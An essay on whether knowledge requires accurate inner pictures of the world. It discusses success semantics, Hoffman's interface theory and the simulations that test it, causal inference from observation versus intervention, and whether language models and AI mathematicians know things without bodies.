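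Virgo and colleagues say that the model belongs to the observer as much as to the thermostat, though the patterns that make the interpretation possible are real. If the same thermostat were in a room that changed by a quarter of a degree between readings, the observer would attribute different beliefs to it, although nothing inside it had changed. If someone opens a window and the room drops to 10 degrees, its belief that the room is above 18.5 is false. But another observer, who cares only whether the pipes freeze, might have attributed a vaguer belief to it that is still true. Nothing in the thermostat determines which observer is right. The carrier's strip is different because her use of the marks fixes what they mean.

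Pak (2023), in *Sensorimotor Contingencies*, argues that skilled action needs no inner model. Pak starts from O'Regan and Noë's idea that sensations change in regular ways as an animal moves. An animal is "attuned" to one of these regularities when it can use it to achieve its goals. One of Pak's main examples is Egbert and Barandiaran's simulated agent, which is built only to repeat movements it has made before. It can bounce either a ball or a diamond off a wall. The diamond flies off at odd angles, but the ball comes back, so the agent can keep a regular pattern only with the ball, which it ends up bouncing almost perfectly. Pak concludes that attunement needs no inner representation of the world. If what we know about the world grows out of attunement, then it is about our interactions with the world, and knowledge in the traditional sense may not exist.

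The ball-bouncing agent shows that skill can arise without anyone setting a target, though, like Herbert, it can do only one thing. It can repeat its past movements only if it keeps some record of them, and a picture theorist may argue that this record represents what the ball does. Pak also describes other models that become attuned by predicting what they will sense and correcting their predictions, so attunement alone doesn't show which method an animal uses.

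The number of things an agent can do is a reason to look for something inside it. Cifuentes notes that the number of possible goals grows too fast with their depth for anyone to store an answer to each. If the resident of an ordinary town can do any five errands among twenty places, in any order, he can carry out 1,860,480 different plans. He can't have learned them separately. He must be putting them together from a much smaller stock of knowledge, such as which streets lead where, which looks something like the cognitive graph of a newcomer learning her way about.

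An agent's mistakes can show whether the stock does what a map does, even if an interactive theorist calls it a set of skills. If the carrier misplaces Corley on her strip, every calculation that involves Corley goes wrong in the same direction. In a list of separate answers, one can be wrong while the rest are right. So mistakes on quite different tasks that all fit a single false belief are evidence that the tasks draw on one inner source.

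Researchers can produce the mistake themselves in a computer program. Richens and Everitt describe a study by Li and colleagues of a network that had learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The researchers found a pattern of activity inside the network that corresponded to the positions of the pieces. When they altered the pattern, the network predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, even for boards that could never occur in a real game. So in at least one case the likeness is in the system and affects what it does, and is not just an observer's interpretation of the behaviour.

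Aguado and López-Moliner's experiment with altered gravity comes close to the same test on people. If a fielder has one expectation about how fast things fall, altering gravity should spoil both her running and her timing. The virtual ball vanished for the last tenth of its flight, and people had to press a button when they thought it was back at eye height. In stronger gravity they pressed too late, as they would if they expected Earth's gravity. But the size of these errors implied that they gave Earth's gravity a weight of about a half, compared with the 19% that explained their running. Aguado and López-Moliner suggest that people rely more on what they already know once they can't see the ball, which would allow for a single expectation whose weight depends on the evidence. The figures would also fit two separate habits, one for running and one for timing, that err in the same direction.

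## Whether useful beliefs must be true

A fielder who expects balls to fall at slightly the wrong rate will still catch most of them, so an expectation can be useful without being quite true. A picture theorist can accept this and still hold that beliefs that keep working must be largely true, because otherwise we could not explain their success. Frank Ramsey, who called beliefs maps by which we steer, linked truth and success more closely. He thought we can work out what a belief is about from the conditions under which acting on it succeeds.

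### What would guarantee success

In 1927 Ramsey gave the example of a chicken that has learned from bad experiences not to eat a certain kind of caterpillar. Avoiding these caterpillars is useful if and only if they are poisonous, so we can treat the habit as a belief that they are poisonous. In 1990 the philosopher J. T. Whyte generalized the idea into the core of a theory called success semantics. In this theory, a belief's truth condition is whatever guarantees that the actions it leads to, in combination with any desire, will fulfil that desire.

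The last part of the rule helps with false beliefs that happen to be useful, which Russell and Moore had used as an objection to James. For example, the carrier's strip shows Corley in the wrong place, which does no harm when she drives to Denham. But a false belief that serves one desire by luck is unlikely to serve all of them.

Actions that rest on many beliefs at once are harder to deal with. A charger at Corley doesn't guarantee that the carrier can charge her van, since she also needs an open road, a plug that fits and power. If we add all these to the truth condition, bad luck alone can make her belief false, as it did on Bickhard's account of the frog. Defenders of the theory answer that an action is guaranteed to succeed only if all the beliefs behind it are true, including the many that the agent never puts into words. But the possible obstacles are endless, and nobody has a belief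 about each of them. Comparing many trips helps somewhat, because a power cut spoils only the trips made that afternoon, while the lack of a charger spoils them all.

Peter Godfrey-Smith objected that if we define a belief's content by success, we can't then use that content to explain success. *Representational Content and the Keys to Success* defends the theory by arguing that such explanations need the link between content and success. The carrier's case suggests how these explanations could work. However we established that her belief was about a charger, the charger itself explains why her van had enough power to get home.

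### From success to truth

The philosopher Philip Kitcher uses success to defend realism about science. Anyone can succeed once by chance, so he points to people who regularly succeed in many different actions using the same body of beliefs. *Practical Success and the Nature of Truth* calls this systematic success. Kitcher thinks we can explain it only if the words and ideas in those beliefs correspond to real things.

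Kitcher's opponents are deflationists, who hold that calling a belief true adds nothing to the belief. On their view, the carrier was able to charge the van because she believed there was a charger at Corley and there was one. *Practical Success and the Nature of Truth* argues that Kitcher's explanation is no better than this, because the causal links that give our words their reference don't explain why our actions succeed. How the name "Corley" became attached to the town, for example, doesn't explain how the van got there. That seems right about names, but it doesn't undermine the picture theorist's main claim, because the deflationist's explanation also requires the town to be where the carrier thinks it is.

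Kitcher extends the argument to things nobody can see, with a strategy he takes from Galileo. Galileo's critics doubted what his telescope showed in the sky, but they could point it at a distant ship and check the result when the ship came in. Once they found it reliable there, they had no particular reason to think it failed further away. Similarly, Kitcher says, we can often check the beliefs of people who succeed regularly, and we find that those beliefs are mostly true, so we should expect the same of successful theories about atoms. Magnus (2003), in *Success, Truth, and the Galilean Strategy*, thinks the strategy gives us reason to believe in many unobservable things, but rejects the general inference from success to truth.

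Regular success supports the beliefs it depends on, but not necessarily the whole theory they belong to. Stahl succeeded with his mistaken theory of phlogiston, but his success depended only on his true belief that heating a metal's ash with charcoal produces the metal. Scientists may need a good deal of further work to find out which beliefs a success depends on.

### Choosing food by its average

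The psychologist Donald Hoffman, the mathematician Chetan Prakash and their colleagues think natural selection explains why perception succeeds, without assuming that perception is accurate. In their "interface theory", perception is like a computer desktop. The icon for a letter may be blue and in a corner of the screen, though the file itself has no colour and isn't in a corner. The icon is useful because it lets someone open the letter without dealing with the computer's circuits.

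Their main mathematical argument appears in Prakash, Stephens and colleagues' *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, which compares two creatures with the same senses. Each sensation could come from several states of the world, and both creatures know each state's probability and payoff. The "truth" creature assumes each sensation comes from its most likely state, and chooses the sensation for which that state has the highest payoff. The "fitness-only" creature averages the payoffs of all the states each sensation could come from, weighted by their probabilities, and chooses the sensation with the highest average.

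In their example, three foods are worth 20, 4 and 3 points. Out of every 13 times the first smell occurs, it comes from the 20-point food once, the 4-point food 9 times and the 3-point food 3 times. Out of every 5 times the second smell occurs, it comes from the 20-point food once, the 4-point food once and the 3-point food 3 times. The truth creature goes by the most likely source of each smell, so it takes the first to mean 4 points and the second to mean 3. It therefore chooses the first, which yields 5 points on average. The fitness-only creature chooses the second, which yields 6.6.

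Prakash and colleagues let such creatures compete for territories and reproduce according to their payoffs. If there are *n* possible sensations, they conclude that, over all possible payoffs and probabilities, the fitness-only creature drives the other to extinction with a probability of at least

(*n* − 3) ÷ (*n* − 1).

This comes to a third for four sensations and 98% for a hundred.

The theorem is a weaker objection to the picture account than its name suggests. The losing creature knows that the second smell has a one-in-five chance of coming from the best food, but ignores this when it chooses. The winner uses everything the two creatures know about the world. A picture theorist can recommend the winner's method, since a weather forecaster who reports a 20% chance of rain gives a more accurate picture than one who says only that it will be dry. Hoffman could answer that selection may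 build the averages into a creature that knows nothing about foods or probabilities. That is possible, but the theorem doesn't compare such a creature with one that makes good use of that knowledge.

The probability in the theorem also depends on how one counts. The proof treats the two creatures' favourite territories as unrelated, although both creatures work from the same payoffs and probabilities. It also counts every possible payoff function, including ones that give nearly equal amounts of food very different values.

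### Two labels for water

The simulations by Hoffman's group raise a more serious problem for picture theorists. Each simulated creature perceives a resource by sorting amounts of it under a few labels, such as colours, and creatures differ in how they sort. A creature counted as accurate if its labels kept the amounts in order. According to *The Interface Theory of Perception*, accurate creatures were never fitter than equally complex creatures tuned to payoff, and they were usually less fit and died out.

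Labels that track how useful something is can serve a creature better than labels that track how much of it there is. A creature with too little water dies of thirst, and one with too much may drown. Suppose pools hold one, two, three or four units of water, all equally common, and drinking from them is worth 1, 6, 9 and 4 points. The creature comes across two pools at a time, sees only a label for each and chooses the one whose label is worth more on average. If its labels are "good" (two or three units) and "bad" (one or four), the good pools average 7.5 points and the bad ones 2.5. At least one of the two pools is good three times in four, so the creature averages ¾ × 7.5 + ¼ × 2.5, or 6.25. If its labels are "little" (one or two) and "much" (three or four), the pools average 3.5 and 6.5 points, and the creature averages only 5.75.

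Now suppose the creature sometimes has to put out a fire, for which the four pools are worth 0, 3, 7 and 10 points. It knows which job it is doing, but its labels stay the same.

| Average points per choice | "Good" and "bad" | "Little" and "much" |
|---|---|---|
| Drinking | 6.25 | 5.75 |
| Putting out a fire | 5.00 | 6.75 |
| Both jobs, equally often | 5.63 | 6.25 |

"Good" and "bad" are useless in a fire, because the smallest and largest pools have the same label. If choices about drinking and choices about fires are equally common, no other pair of labels beats "little" and "much". But if fewer than two choices in nine involve a fire, the creature does better with "good" and "bad".

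### Beetles and simulated foragers

Martínez (2019), in *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth*, rebuilt Hoffman's model to test this kind of case. A creature with four ordered labels chooses between resources that vary along a scale from 0 to 1. When the payoff peaks in the middle of the scale, the best accurate labelling yields 0.48 and the best labelling tuned to payoff yields 0.67, as Hoffman would expect.

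Martínez then added a second circumstance, modelled on bark beetles, which choose a tree by both its smell and the colour of its bark. The best smell is at 0.2 on the scale for dark trees and 0.8 for light trees. The two kinds of tree are equally common, and the beetle can see which kind it is on. Accurate labels yield a payoff of 0.66, compared with 0.44 for the best payoff-tuned labels, and they do better whenever the two best smells are more than about 0.15 apart. However, only the beetle with accurate labels changes its choice with the bark in this comparison. The others choose the same label on every tree, so some of the difference may come from flexible choice rather than accurate smelling.

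Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, avoided this problem by letting every creature adjust its choices to its current goal. They simulated populations of 1,000 creatures, each of which gave one of two labels to each of 11 amounts of a resource. The creatures made 100 choices per generation and left offspring in proportion to their payoffs, with occasional mutations. Berke and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of 1,500 generations for each number of goals. They left out goals for which more of the resource was always better or always worse, because those would favour accurate labels from the start.

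Labels that kept the amounts in order became the most common in only 8% of simulations with one goal, 12% with five, over half with 200, and 97% with 2,000. So many goals were necessary because the computer drew them at random and they were often alike. With just two goals whose payoffs hardly overlapped, ordered labels became the most common every time, and with about 50% overlap they did so in 91% of simulations.

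These results depend on the creature using the same labels for every goal. If a pool of water looked different to the creature when it was thirsty than when it was fighting a fire, the creature could have a separate set of payoff labels for each goal. Berke and colleagues argue that human perception doesn't change with goals in this way. Someone who has measured the two lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion still sees one as longer. Because psychologists dispute how far goals can change what people see, Berke and colleagues make their conclusion conditional on perception being mostly fixed.

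Prakash and colleagues anticipated that payoffs might change, and replied that the theorem holds at each moment, whatever the payoffs are then. But the fitness-only creature must work out new average payoffs whenever its goal changes, which requires knowing which states of the world go with which sensations. That knowledge is the same for drinking and for firefighting, so the more goals the creature has, the more it gains from an accurate record.

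### The distinctions worth keeping

Dalla Riva's *Between Interface and Truth* (2026) proves mathematically what Berke and colleagues had simulated. A creature uses one fixed set of labels for many tasks, and has to estimate from the label what each thing is worth for the current task. The more two things differ in value across the tasks, the more the creature loses by giving them the same label. In the water example, the smallest and largest pools differ by only 3 points for drinking but by 10 for a fire, so a creature that gives both the same label loses a lot. Dalla Riva proves that, if there are enough labels, selection preserves every distinction that matters for some task. Things that are worth the same for every task can share a label without loss. Hoffman's result is the special case of a creature with one task.

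Dalla Riva also reports the psychologist Barton Anderson's argument that even one goal can require accuracy if the creature can change its situation. A creature that feels only that its water level is "bad" doesn't know whether to drink or to stop drinking. *Three Dimensional Spatial Cognition (2024)* similarly argues that animals such as bees and bats need an accurate inner model of the space around them. Angelucci et al. reach a more modest result in *Does Evolution Favor Accurate Perception*. When they add changes in the environment to Hoffman's model, a creature with at least partly accurate vision does better.

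A creature does not gain simply by having more information in any of these models. Shtraukh-Adamsky, Adamsky and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Less Information Pay?*, worked through every way of labelling a world with four equally likely states. In one of their examples, applied here to the four pools, a creature has to say whether a pool is one of the two largest. With the labels "little" and "much", it is always right. With three labels, one for pools of two units, one for pools of four and one for pools of either one or three, it has more information on average (1.5 bits instead of 1) but is right only 75% of the time.

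They also found that splitting a label into finer ones never lowered the best possible score, because the creature can ignore the extra distinction. Finer labels can hurt it only if they have some drawback, such as needing a larger brain. A creature with a separate label for each pool would average 6.63 points when drinking, only 0.38 more than with "good" and "bad". If it also had to put out fires half the time, it would average 6.88, or 0.63 more than with "little" and "much". A second goal can therefore make a more detailed picture worth having despite its drawbacks.

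### Does the argument undermine itself?

Hoffman goes much further, and thinks that space, time and physical objects belong to our interface and that reality may be nothing like them. But biologists learned about natural selection by looking at fossils, animals and DNA, which on his view are also icons in that interface. One commentary, *Is Interface Theory a Special Case of Q-morphs or Full-blown Solipsism?*, calls the thesis self-contradictory.

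Hoffman and Prakash (2014) reply in *Objects of consciousness* that the argument needs only the abstract core of Darwin's theory: things vary, some variants survive better, and the survivors are retained. This could be true of things that aren't bodies in space. But the abstract theory doesn't imply that anything has ever evolved. To apply it to human senses, they need evidence that selection shaped those senses, and people gathered that evidence by using their senses.

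They could instead argue from what their opponents believe. Many vision scientists hold that perception is accurate and that natural selection made it so. If selection favoured inaccurate perception, these scientists would have to give up one of these beliefs, whatever Hoffman believed. This is a legitimate way to argue, but it would show only that accurate perception and evolution by selection are incompatible, not that accurate perception is the one to give up.

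Another critic, John Hummel, objected that if the interface theory were true, we could never know it. In the Psychonomic Society's *Exploring the interface theory of perception*, Hoffman's group answers that nobody can prove any scientific theory. That is true, but most theories don't imply that the observations supporting them are misleading. *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness* adds that scientists also rely on their own perceptual concepts when they measure light or sound with instruments, so a match between a measurement and a sensation shows only that two experiences agree. The constructivist made the same argument about the surveyors, and it is a problem for Hoffman's own evidence. One of his favourite examples is an Australian jewel beetle whose males try to mate with brown beer bottles, which we can call a mistake only because we can tell a bottle from a beetle.

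### Which goals, and how many?

These models give picture theorists limited support. Evolutionary epistemologists such as Lorenz hoped that selection would make our ideas resemble the world, and it seems to do so for features that matter to several activities, such as amount and distance, if perception stays the same from one activity to the next. The resemblance can be coarse, since the usual winner in Berke and colleagues' simulations could only tell roughly the lower half of the scale from the upper half. Berke and colleagues allow that a dung beetle, whose ball of dung may serve a single goal, could have an interface of Hoffman's kind. If nothing a species does depends on some feature of the world, selection gives us no reason to expect its members to perceive that feature correctly, or at all.

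Interactive theorists can point out that payoff alone decides which creatures survive in these models, and that accuracy comes from the variety of things a creature does, which supports their account of how knowledge arises. But labels that preserve the order of amounts share structure with those amounts, and a creature with two very different goals does better because of this shared structure. Viability for one purpose is therefore a much weaker standard than viability for many. If one set of ideas has to serve enough different purposes, the ideas that work best will usually be accurate about whatever those purposes depend on.

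The same reasoning suggests that Kitcher's argument would be stronger if it appealed to varied successes, which are better evidence of truth than repeated ones. A driver who has gone straight from Ashby to Denham a thousand times has learned nothing about whether the mark for Corley is in the right place. A driver who has used that mark to plan a charging stop, tell a customer when to expect a parcel and arrange to meet a friend halfway to Barton has tested it in three ways, and at least one of them would probably have gone wrong if the mark were misplaced.

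## Whether watching can replace acting

The driver who used the mark for Corley in three ways tested it by acting on it. But people learn most of what they know about the world by watching, listening and reading, so an interactive theorist has to explain what acting adds. The clearest answer comes from the study of cause and effect.

### Two lamps

Suppose a woman can see a red lamp and a green lamp through the window of a locked workshop. She looks in at random moments for a year. In a typical hundred glances, she sees both lamps on 45 times, both off 45 times, only the red one on 5 times and only the green one on 5 times.

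Perhaps the red lamp controls the green one through a sensor that is wrong one time in ten, or perhaps the green lamp controls the red one through the same sort of sensor. Both arrangements produce the same 45, 45, 5 and 5, so another year at the window would make her surer of those four figures but wouldn't tell her which arrangement she was looking at. Now she borrows a key, goes in and switches on the red lamp herself. If red controls green, the green lamp will be on with probability 0.9. If green controls red, she has only overridden the sensor, and the green lamp will be on with probability 0.5, as before.

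Statisticians write P(green | red) for the probability that green is on given that she *finds* red on. This is 0.9 in both workshops. They write P(green | do(red)) for the probability that green is on if she *switches* red on, and this differs between the workshops.

A hidden switch might also control both lamps. If it is on half the time and each lamp independently matches it about 94.7% of the time, the lamps again agree nine times out of ten, but switching on the red lamp does not affect the green one. Watching continuously to see which lamp changes first would help a little, but it could also mislead her, since the switch might light red a second before green, much as a barometer falls before a storm without causing it.

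### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about causes into three levels, which correspond roughly to seeing, doing and imagining what would have happened otherwise. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, prove that answers at one level almost never settle the questions at the level above. Answers about seeing never settle the questions about doing, because for any system, some other system would produce the same observations but respond differently when somebody acted on it.

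Adding a third lamp may not help. Suppose that either red influences blue and blue influences green, or green influences blue and blue influences red, with a 10% chance of a mismatch at each step. Both arrangements again produce identical patterns of light. But if someone switches on red, green is on 82% of the time in the first arrangement and 50% in the second.

Bareinboim and colleagues also give an imaginary example in which watching suggests the wrong action. The survival rate is 43 percentage points higher among patients who take a certain drug than among those who don't. But only 25% of patients would survive if doctors gave it to everyone, compared with 40% if they gave it to no one. The doctors are good at picking the patients whom the drug suits, so somebody who looks only at the records will mistake the effect of the doctors' judgement for the effect of the drug.

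Acting has a limit of the same kind. Suppose a trial finds that half of the treated patients recover and half of the untreated ones do too. The treatment may do nothing, or it may save half of all patients and kill the other half, who would have recovered without it. Every trial would come out the same either way. If a patient took the treatment and died, no experiment can show whether it killed him or made no difference, because nobody can go back and leave him untreated. To answer, someone has to know how the treatment works, which an interactive theorist can't equate with knowing what happens when one gives it.

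Observers can lack a lot of information. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) constructs systems of *n* variables for which a short, fixed-length description is enough to answer every question about what one would observe, but answering the questions about interventions takes a number of bits that grows with *n*². Doubling the number of variables therefore roughly quadruples the missing information, even for someone with unlimited observations. These are worst cases, and the gap will be smaller in many real systems.

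### When something else does the acting

The theorem allows someone to learn about causes by watching, but only with an added assumption. Sometimes a mild assumption is enough. If red and green vary independently of each other but each is correlated with blue, blue probably causes neither, because if it caused one of them, red and green would be correlated. This inference assumes only that the influences don't happen to cancel out exactly.

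Observation reveals causes best when something other than the observer has intervened. American men born in the 1930s earned about 7% more for each extra year of education, but people who stay at school longer may also differ in talent or ambition. *Natural experiments help answer important questions* (Nobel Prize, 2021) describes how the economists Joshua Angrist and Alan Krueger used birthdays to separate the effect of schooling from these differences. Children born in the same calendar year started school on the same day but could leave when they turned 16 or 17, so those born early in the year could leave after less schooling. As adults they earned less. Angrist and Krueger estimated that an extra year of schooling raised earnings by 9%. To illustrate with round figures, if people born late in the year had a tenth of a year more schooling on average and earned 0.9% more, a full year would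 raise earnings by 9%.

The calendar and the law kept some people at school longer, more or less at random, and the economists recognised this without intervening. Their estimate depends on the assumption that a person's birthday affects earnings only through schooling. If poorer families had more of their babies in winter, for example, the calculation would attribute the effects of poverty to the missing months of school. As Angrist later showed with Guido Imbens, the estimate applies only to people who left school because the rules let them, which excludes anyone who was going to university regardless.

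The woman in the workshop needs an assumption too, that her switching of the red lamp is independent of whatever else affects the green one. If she only goes in after dark, when the green lamp is usually on anyway, she may think that her switching turned it on. Experimenters toss coins to decide whom to treat because their own choices could depend on things that also affect the result. Someone or something else could set the red lamp independently and she could still learn from it, but she would need to know that it had been set that way.

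### The kitten carousel

Even where an ideal observer could learn from the data alone, an animal may have to move itself to learn. Richard Held and Alan Hein published the best-known experiment on this in 1963. They raised ten pairs of kittens in the dark. According to *Rediscovering Richard Held*, each pair then spent three hours a day for eight weeks in a lit carousel. One kitten walked while the other rode, and a mechanism moved the rider as the walker moved, so both saw much the same things. Held and Hein then put the kittens on a visual cliff, a sheet of glass with a surface just under one side and an apparent drop under the other. The walkers avoided the drop, but the riders showed no sign of telling the two sides apart. Held and Hein concluded that an animal has to move itself to develop normal visual skills.

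Walking might matter because a kitten that takes a step knows that it took one, and can connect the step with the change in what it sees. The riding kitten sees the same change without having done anything to cause it, like the woman at the window.

Held and Hein's team later ruled out the possibility that riding merely made kittens timid. They let kittens walk with one eye open and ride with only the other open. Each kitten then passed the tests with the eye it had used while walking and failed with the other.

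Even so, the results have at least two other possible explanations. Froese and Ortiz-Garin (2020), in *Where Is the Action in Perception*, report the suggestion that the riders saw depth but hadn't learned to connect what they saw with commands to their legs. The experiment with one eye doesn't rule this out, since a kitten might have to learn the connection separately for each eye. The second explanation involves attention. In 1988 Richard Walk and colleagues gave some riders toy cars to watch, and let others start their own cart by lifting their heads. Both groups avoided the drop, but kittens that had seen as much light with nothing to interest them did not. Walk's group concluded that attention mattered rather than walking. But their kittens could turn their heads and eyes, so they weren't only watching.

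Experiments on adults are just as hard to interpret. Held found that people wearing prisms that shifted their view sideways learned to correct for the shift if they walked about, but not if they rode in a wheelchair, whether someone pushed them or they drove it themselves. Several other laboratories found no difference between moving and being moved, and some found that people adapted without moving at all. By the late 1970s most researchers thought that moving oneself helps but isn't essential.

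*The role of locomotion in psychological development* suggests why acting would help human infants. When an adult carries a baby forwards, the scene may stream past in any direction, depending on how the adult holds the baby. Most carried babies are also looking at nothing in particular, which the article calls "visual idle". A crawling baby looks where she is going, so moving forwards keeps producing the same visual pattern. On this account, acting is a good way to get regular data, but a baby could in principle get the same data without acting.

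To test whether control matters in itself, an experimenter has to give two animals the same movements and sensations while letting only one decide what to do, which has proved difficult. In a modern version of the carousel, two mice stood on large balls in front of screens, and one mouse's walking moved both balls and both scenes. The other mouse's visual cortex developed poorly. But Froese and Ortiz-Garin point out that this mouse could still try to walk in its own way, so what it saw had no regular relation to what it did. That mismatch, rather than the lack of control, may have impaired its development.

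Froese and Ortiz-Garin tried to avoid this with 35 pairs of blindfolded people. Each pair held two devices that turned the distance of nearby objects into vibrations. The devices were fixed to a single bar, which one person slid while the other let it carry their hand along. Both had to say which of two objects, one 5 cm across and the other 8 cm, was wider. Froese and Ortiz-Garin found no evidence that the people who moved the bar judged better than their partners. This is weak evidence against the need for control, because the volunteers had learned to perceive space long ago, and several said afterwards that they had solved the task without perceiving space at all.

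### Reading as watching

Language models are a more extreme case of learning without acting than any of the kittens. A language model, such as the one behind the first version of ChatGPT, is a program that learns to predict the next word across an enormous amount of text. During that stage of its training, it neither moves nor sees anything.

Goddu, Noë and Thompson, in *LLMs don't know anything*, reply to two scientists who had proposed that language models have a practical kind of knowledge and perhaps some knowledge of the world. They object that this treats a mere model as an agent. One might likewise say that the carrier's strip knows nothing, though people can learn about the road from it. They also dispute that language models understand causes. Rafiee and Sutton (2026), in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, repeat their traffic-light example. A system that has watched enough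 traffic lights can predict green, yellow and red perfectly, but it may still not know that pressing the button at the crossing changes the sequence, or what to do when the light breaks down. Yellow comes before red but doesn't cause it, since a timer causes both, like the hidden switch in the workshop.

Anthony Chemero, one of Gibson's followers, thinks the trouble with large language models (LLMs) is that they lack bodies. Chemero (2023), in *LLMs differ from human cognition because they are not embodied*, holds that a science of the mind has to study people as embodied, social animals. In University of Cincinnati's *AI not intelligent like its maker* (2023), he says LLMs "don't actually know what the things they say mean". The Conversation's *It takes a body to understand the world* makes a similar argument about GPT-3, an early language model. Someone who has handled a sandwich's paper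 wrapper knows that she could also scrunch it into a ball and throw it, or cover her hair with it. The article argues that a system without hands or hair cannot see such uses.

People write down what they did as well as what they saw, so a reader can learn from actions she didn't take. Suppose a neighbour writes to tell the woman that he switched on the red lamp and the green one stayed off. That would happen one time in ten if red controlled green, and one time in two if it didn't. If she thought the two equally likely beforehand, the odds are now five to one that red doesn't control green, and a second letter like it would make them twenty-five to one, though she hasn't touched either lamp. Recipes, repair manuals and laboratory reports are full of similar accounts of what people did and what happened. The theorem about seeing and doing therefore doesn't prevent a reader from learning about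 causes from text, as long as she can tell "I switched it on" from "I found it on".

An enactivist will answer that she can tell the difference because she has switched things on herself, while a language model can explain "switch" only with other words. This is the strongest enactivist point, but it is hard to say how much follows from it. People blind from birth learn a great deal about colours from conversation, including which ones match and what they warn of. They also have hands and other senses, so their case shows that talk can supply much of the knowledge that one kind of experience would give, but not that it could replace all experience at once.

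Texts also seldom mention what everyone already knows from handling things, such as how firmly to hold an egg. The women who learned the RAND building from a floor plan were good at placing its rooms on paper but bad at pointing to them. A reader of text would probably have similarly uneven abilities.

### Taxis and planets

Researchers can test what a network has learned by watching if they know exactly what it watched. Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained networks of the kind used in language models on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. The networks nearly always proposed a legal next turn. But the street map their predictions implied was badly wrong, with streets that don't exist, some crossing over others at impossible angles. When the researchers introduced detours at a rate of 1%, the share of valid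 routes fell from nearly 100% to about two-thirds.

A network trained on random routes through the same streets recovered the map much better than one trained on sensible journeys. A taxi driver who takes the shortest route leaves most turnings untried, and someone who watches only such drivers never sees where those turnings lead.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues trained a network on the orbits of planets in simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions well. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet, which should be easy for a network that has learned Newton's law of gravitation. Its force predictions were poor, and the formula that best fitted them wasn't Newton's and changed with the sample of solar systems.

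These results show that good prediction doesn't guarantee a good model of whatever produces the data, but not that watching can never yield one. The network that learned Othello from lists of moves formed something like a picture of the board. Newton couldn't push the planets either, but he could swing pendulums and drop things, and he assumed that the same law held in the sky. Vafa's networks were each trained on only one kind of data, so they had nothing comparable to draw on. The large systems of 2026 were trained on Newton's work as well as tables of orbits, so we can't infer what they lack from what these small networks lacked.

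Whether large systems have such models in any sense that matters is still in dispute. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace the dispute to deep disagreements about what language and cognition are, which would explain why new results have not settled it. Hussain, Mata and Wulff, in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, object that people who call the systems "just" next-word predictors rarely say which capacity is missing. Vafa's group does name a specific capacity and tests for it.

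### Practising in software

The leading systems no longer learn only by reading. After that first stage, developers also train them by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and gets a reward when they work. It may write a program, run it, read the error message, change one line and run it again. If the program now works, the system has learned what the line was doing, just as the woman does when she lets herself into the workshop.

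Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, thinks this is the right direction. Rafiee and Sutton argue that language models imitate people and can't judge their own output without an outside signal, while a system that learns from its own trials can tell whether its behaviour had good results. But they think such a system only partly resembles living things, because its developers choose the reward. They leave open what should count as a body, and ask whether a program with tools might qualify.

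On Bickhard's account of error, such a system seems to pass, at least within software, because it anticipated that the program would run and the program didn't. It fails for enactivists who tie thinking to self-making, because nothing the program does keeps the system in existence. The complaint about outside signals needs qualifying, since a child building a tower doesn't decide whether it stands up either. But the child has a say in whether to build a tower, and the system may not.

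### Mathematics without a body

Mathematics is an unusually good test of whether knowledge needs a body, because some people have claimed that even mathematics needs one. George Lakoff and Rafael Núñez argued in *Where Mathematics Comes From* (2000) that people build it out of bodily experience, starting with activities like collecting objects into piles and walking along a path. Piaget had traced it to the coordination of actions, as in his example of the boy and his pebbles.

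In 2026, AI systems proved mathematical results that no person had been able to prove. The Jacobian conjecture says, roughly, that if polynomial formulas move points so that the volume of every small region changes by the same factor, other polynomial formulas can move the points back. A counterexample found with the AI model Fable showed that this is false in three or more dimensions. Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that the counterexample can be verified extremely quickly but would be very unlikely to be found by brute force. In December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (December 2026). The model constructed spaces that match the four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly, and the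 main result has been verified in the proof-checking language Lean.

So a mathematician doesn't need a body. Finding a counterexample that brute force would almost certainly have missed takes some grasp of where to look, even if one insists that producing proofs is different from understanding them. It is hard to see how a body would have helped the systems, since human topologists have never moved around in four dimensions either.

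The claim about where mathematics came from could still be true. The systems learned from books by people who had counted pebbles and walked along paths, and they may have picked up from those books whatever bodily experience contributed to mathematics. Testing this would require a system that developed mathematics without reading any human mathematics.

Piaget's version of the interactive account holds up rather better than Lakoff and Núñez's, because a program can order symbols, pair them and undo its operations. A system that practises by writing proofs and submitting them to a checker is acting in this sense, and it gets feedback when a proof is wrong. This supports a form of the account in which knowledge requires operations but no particular body.

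The problem with the lamps also doesn't arise in mathematics, because anyone with a proof and the patience to check it has everything needed to tell whether the theorem is true. Hospital records leave out some of the evidence on whether a drug works, so even a system clever enough to prove the theorem would need a trial, or a report of one, to find out.
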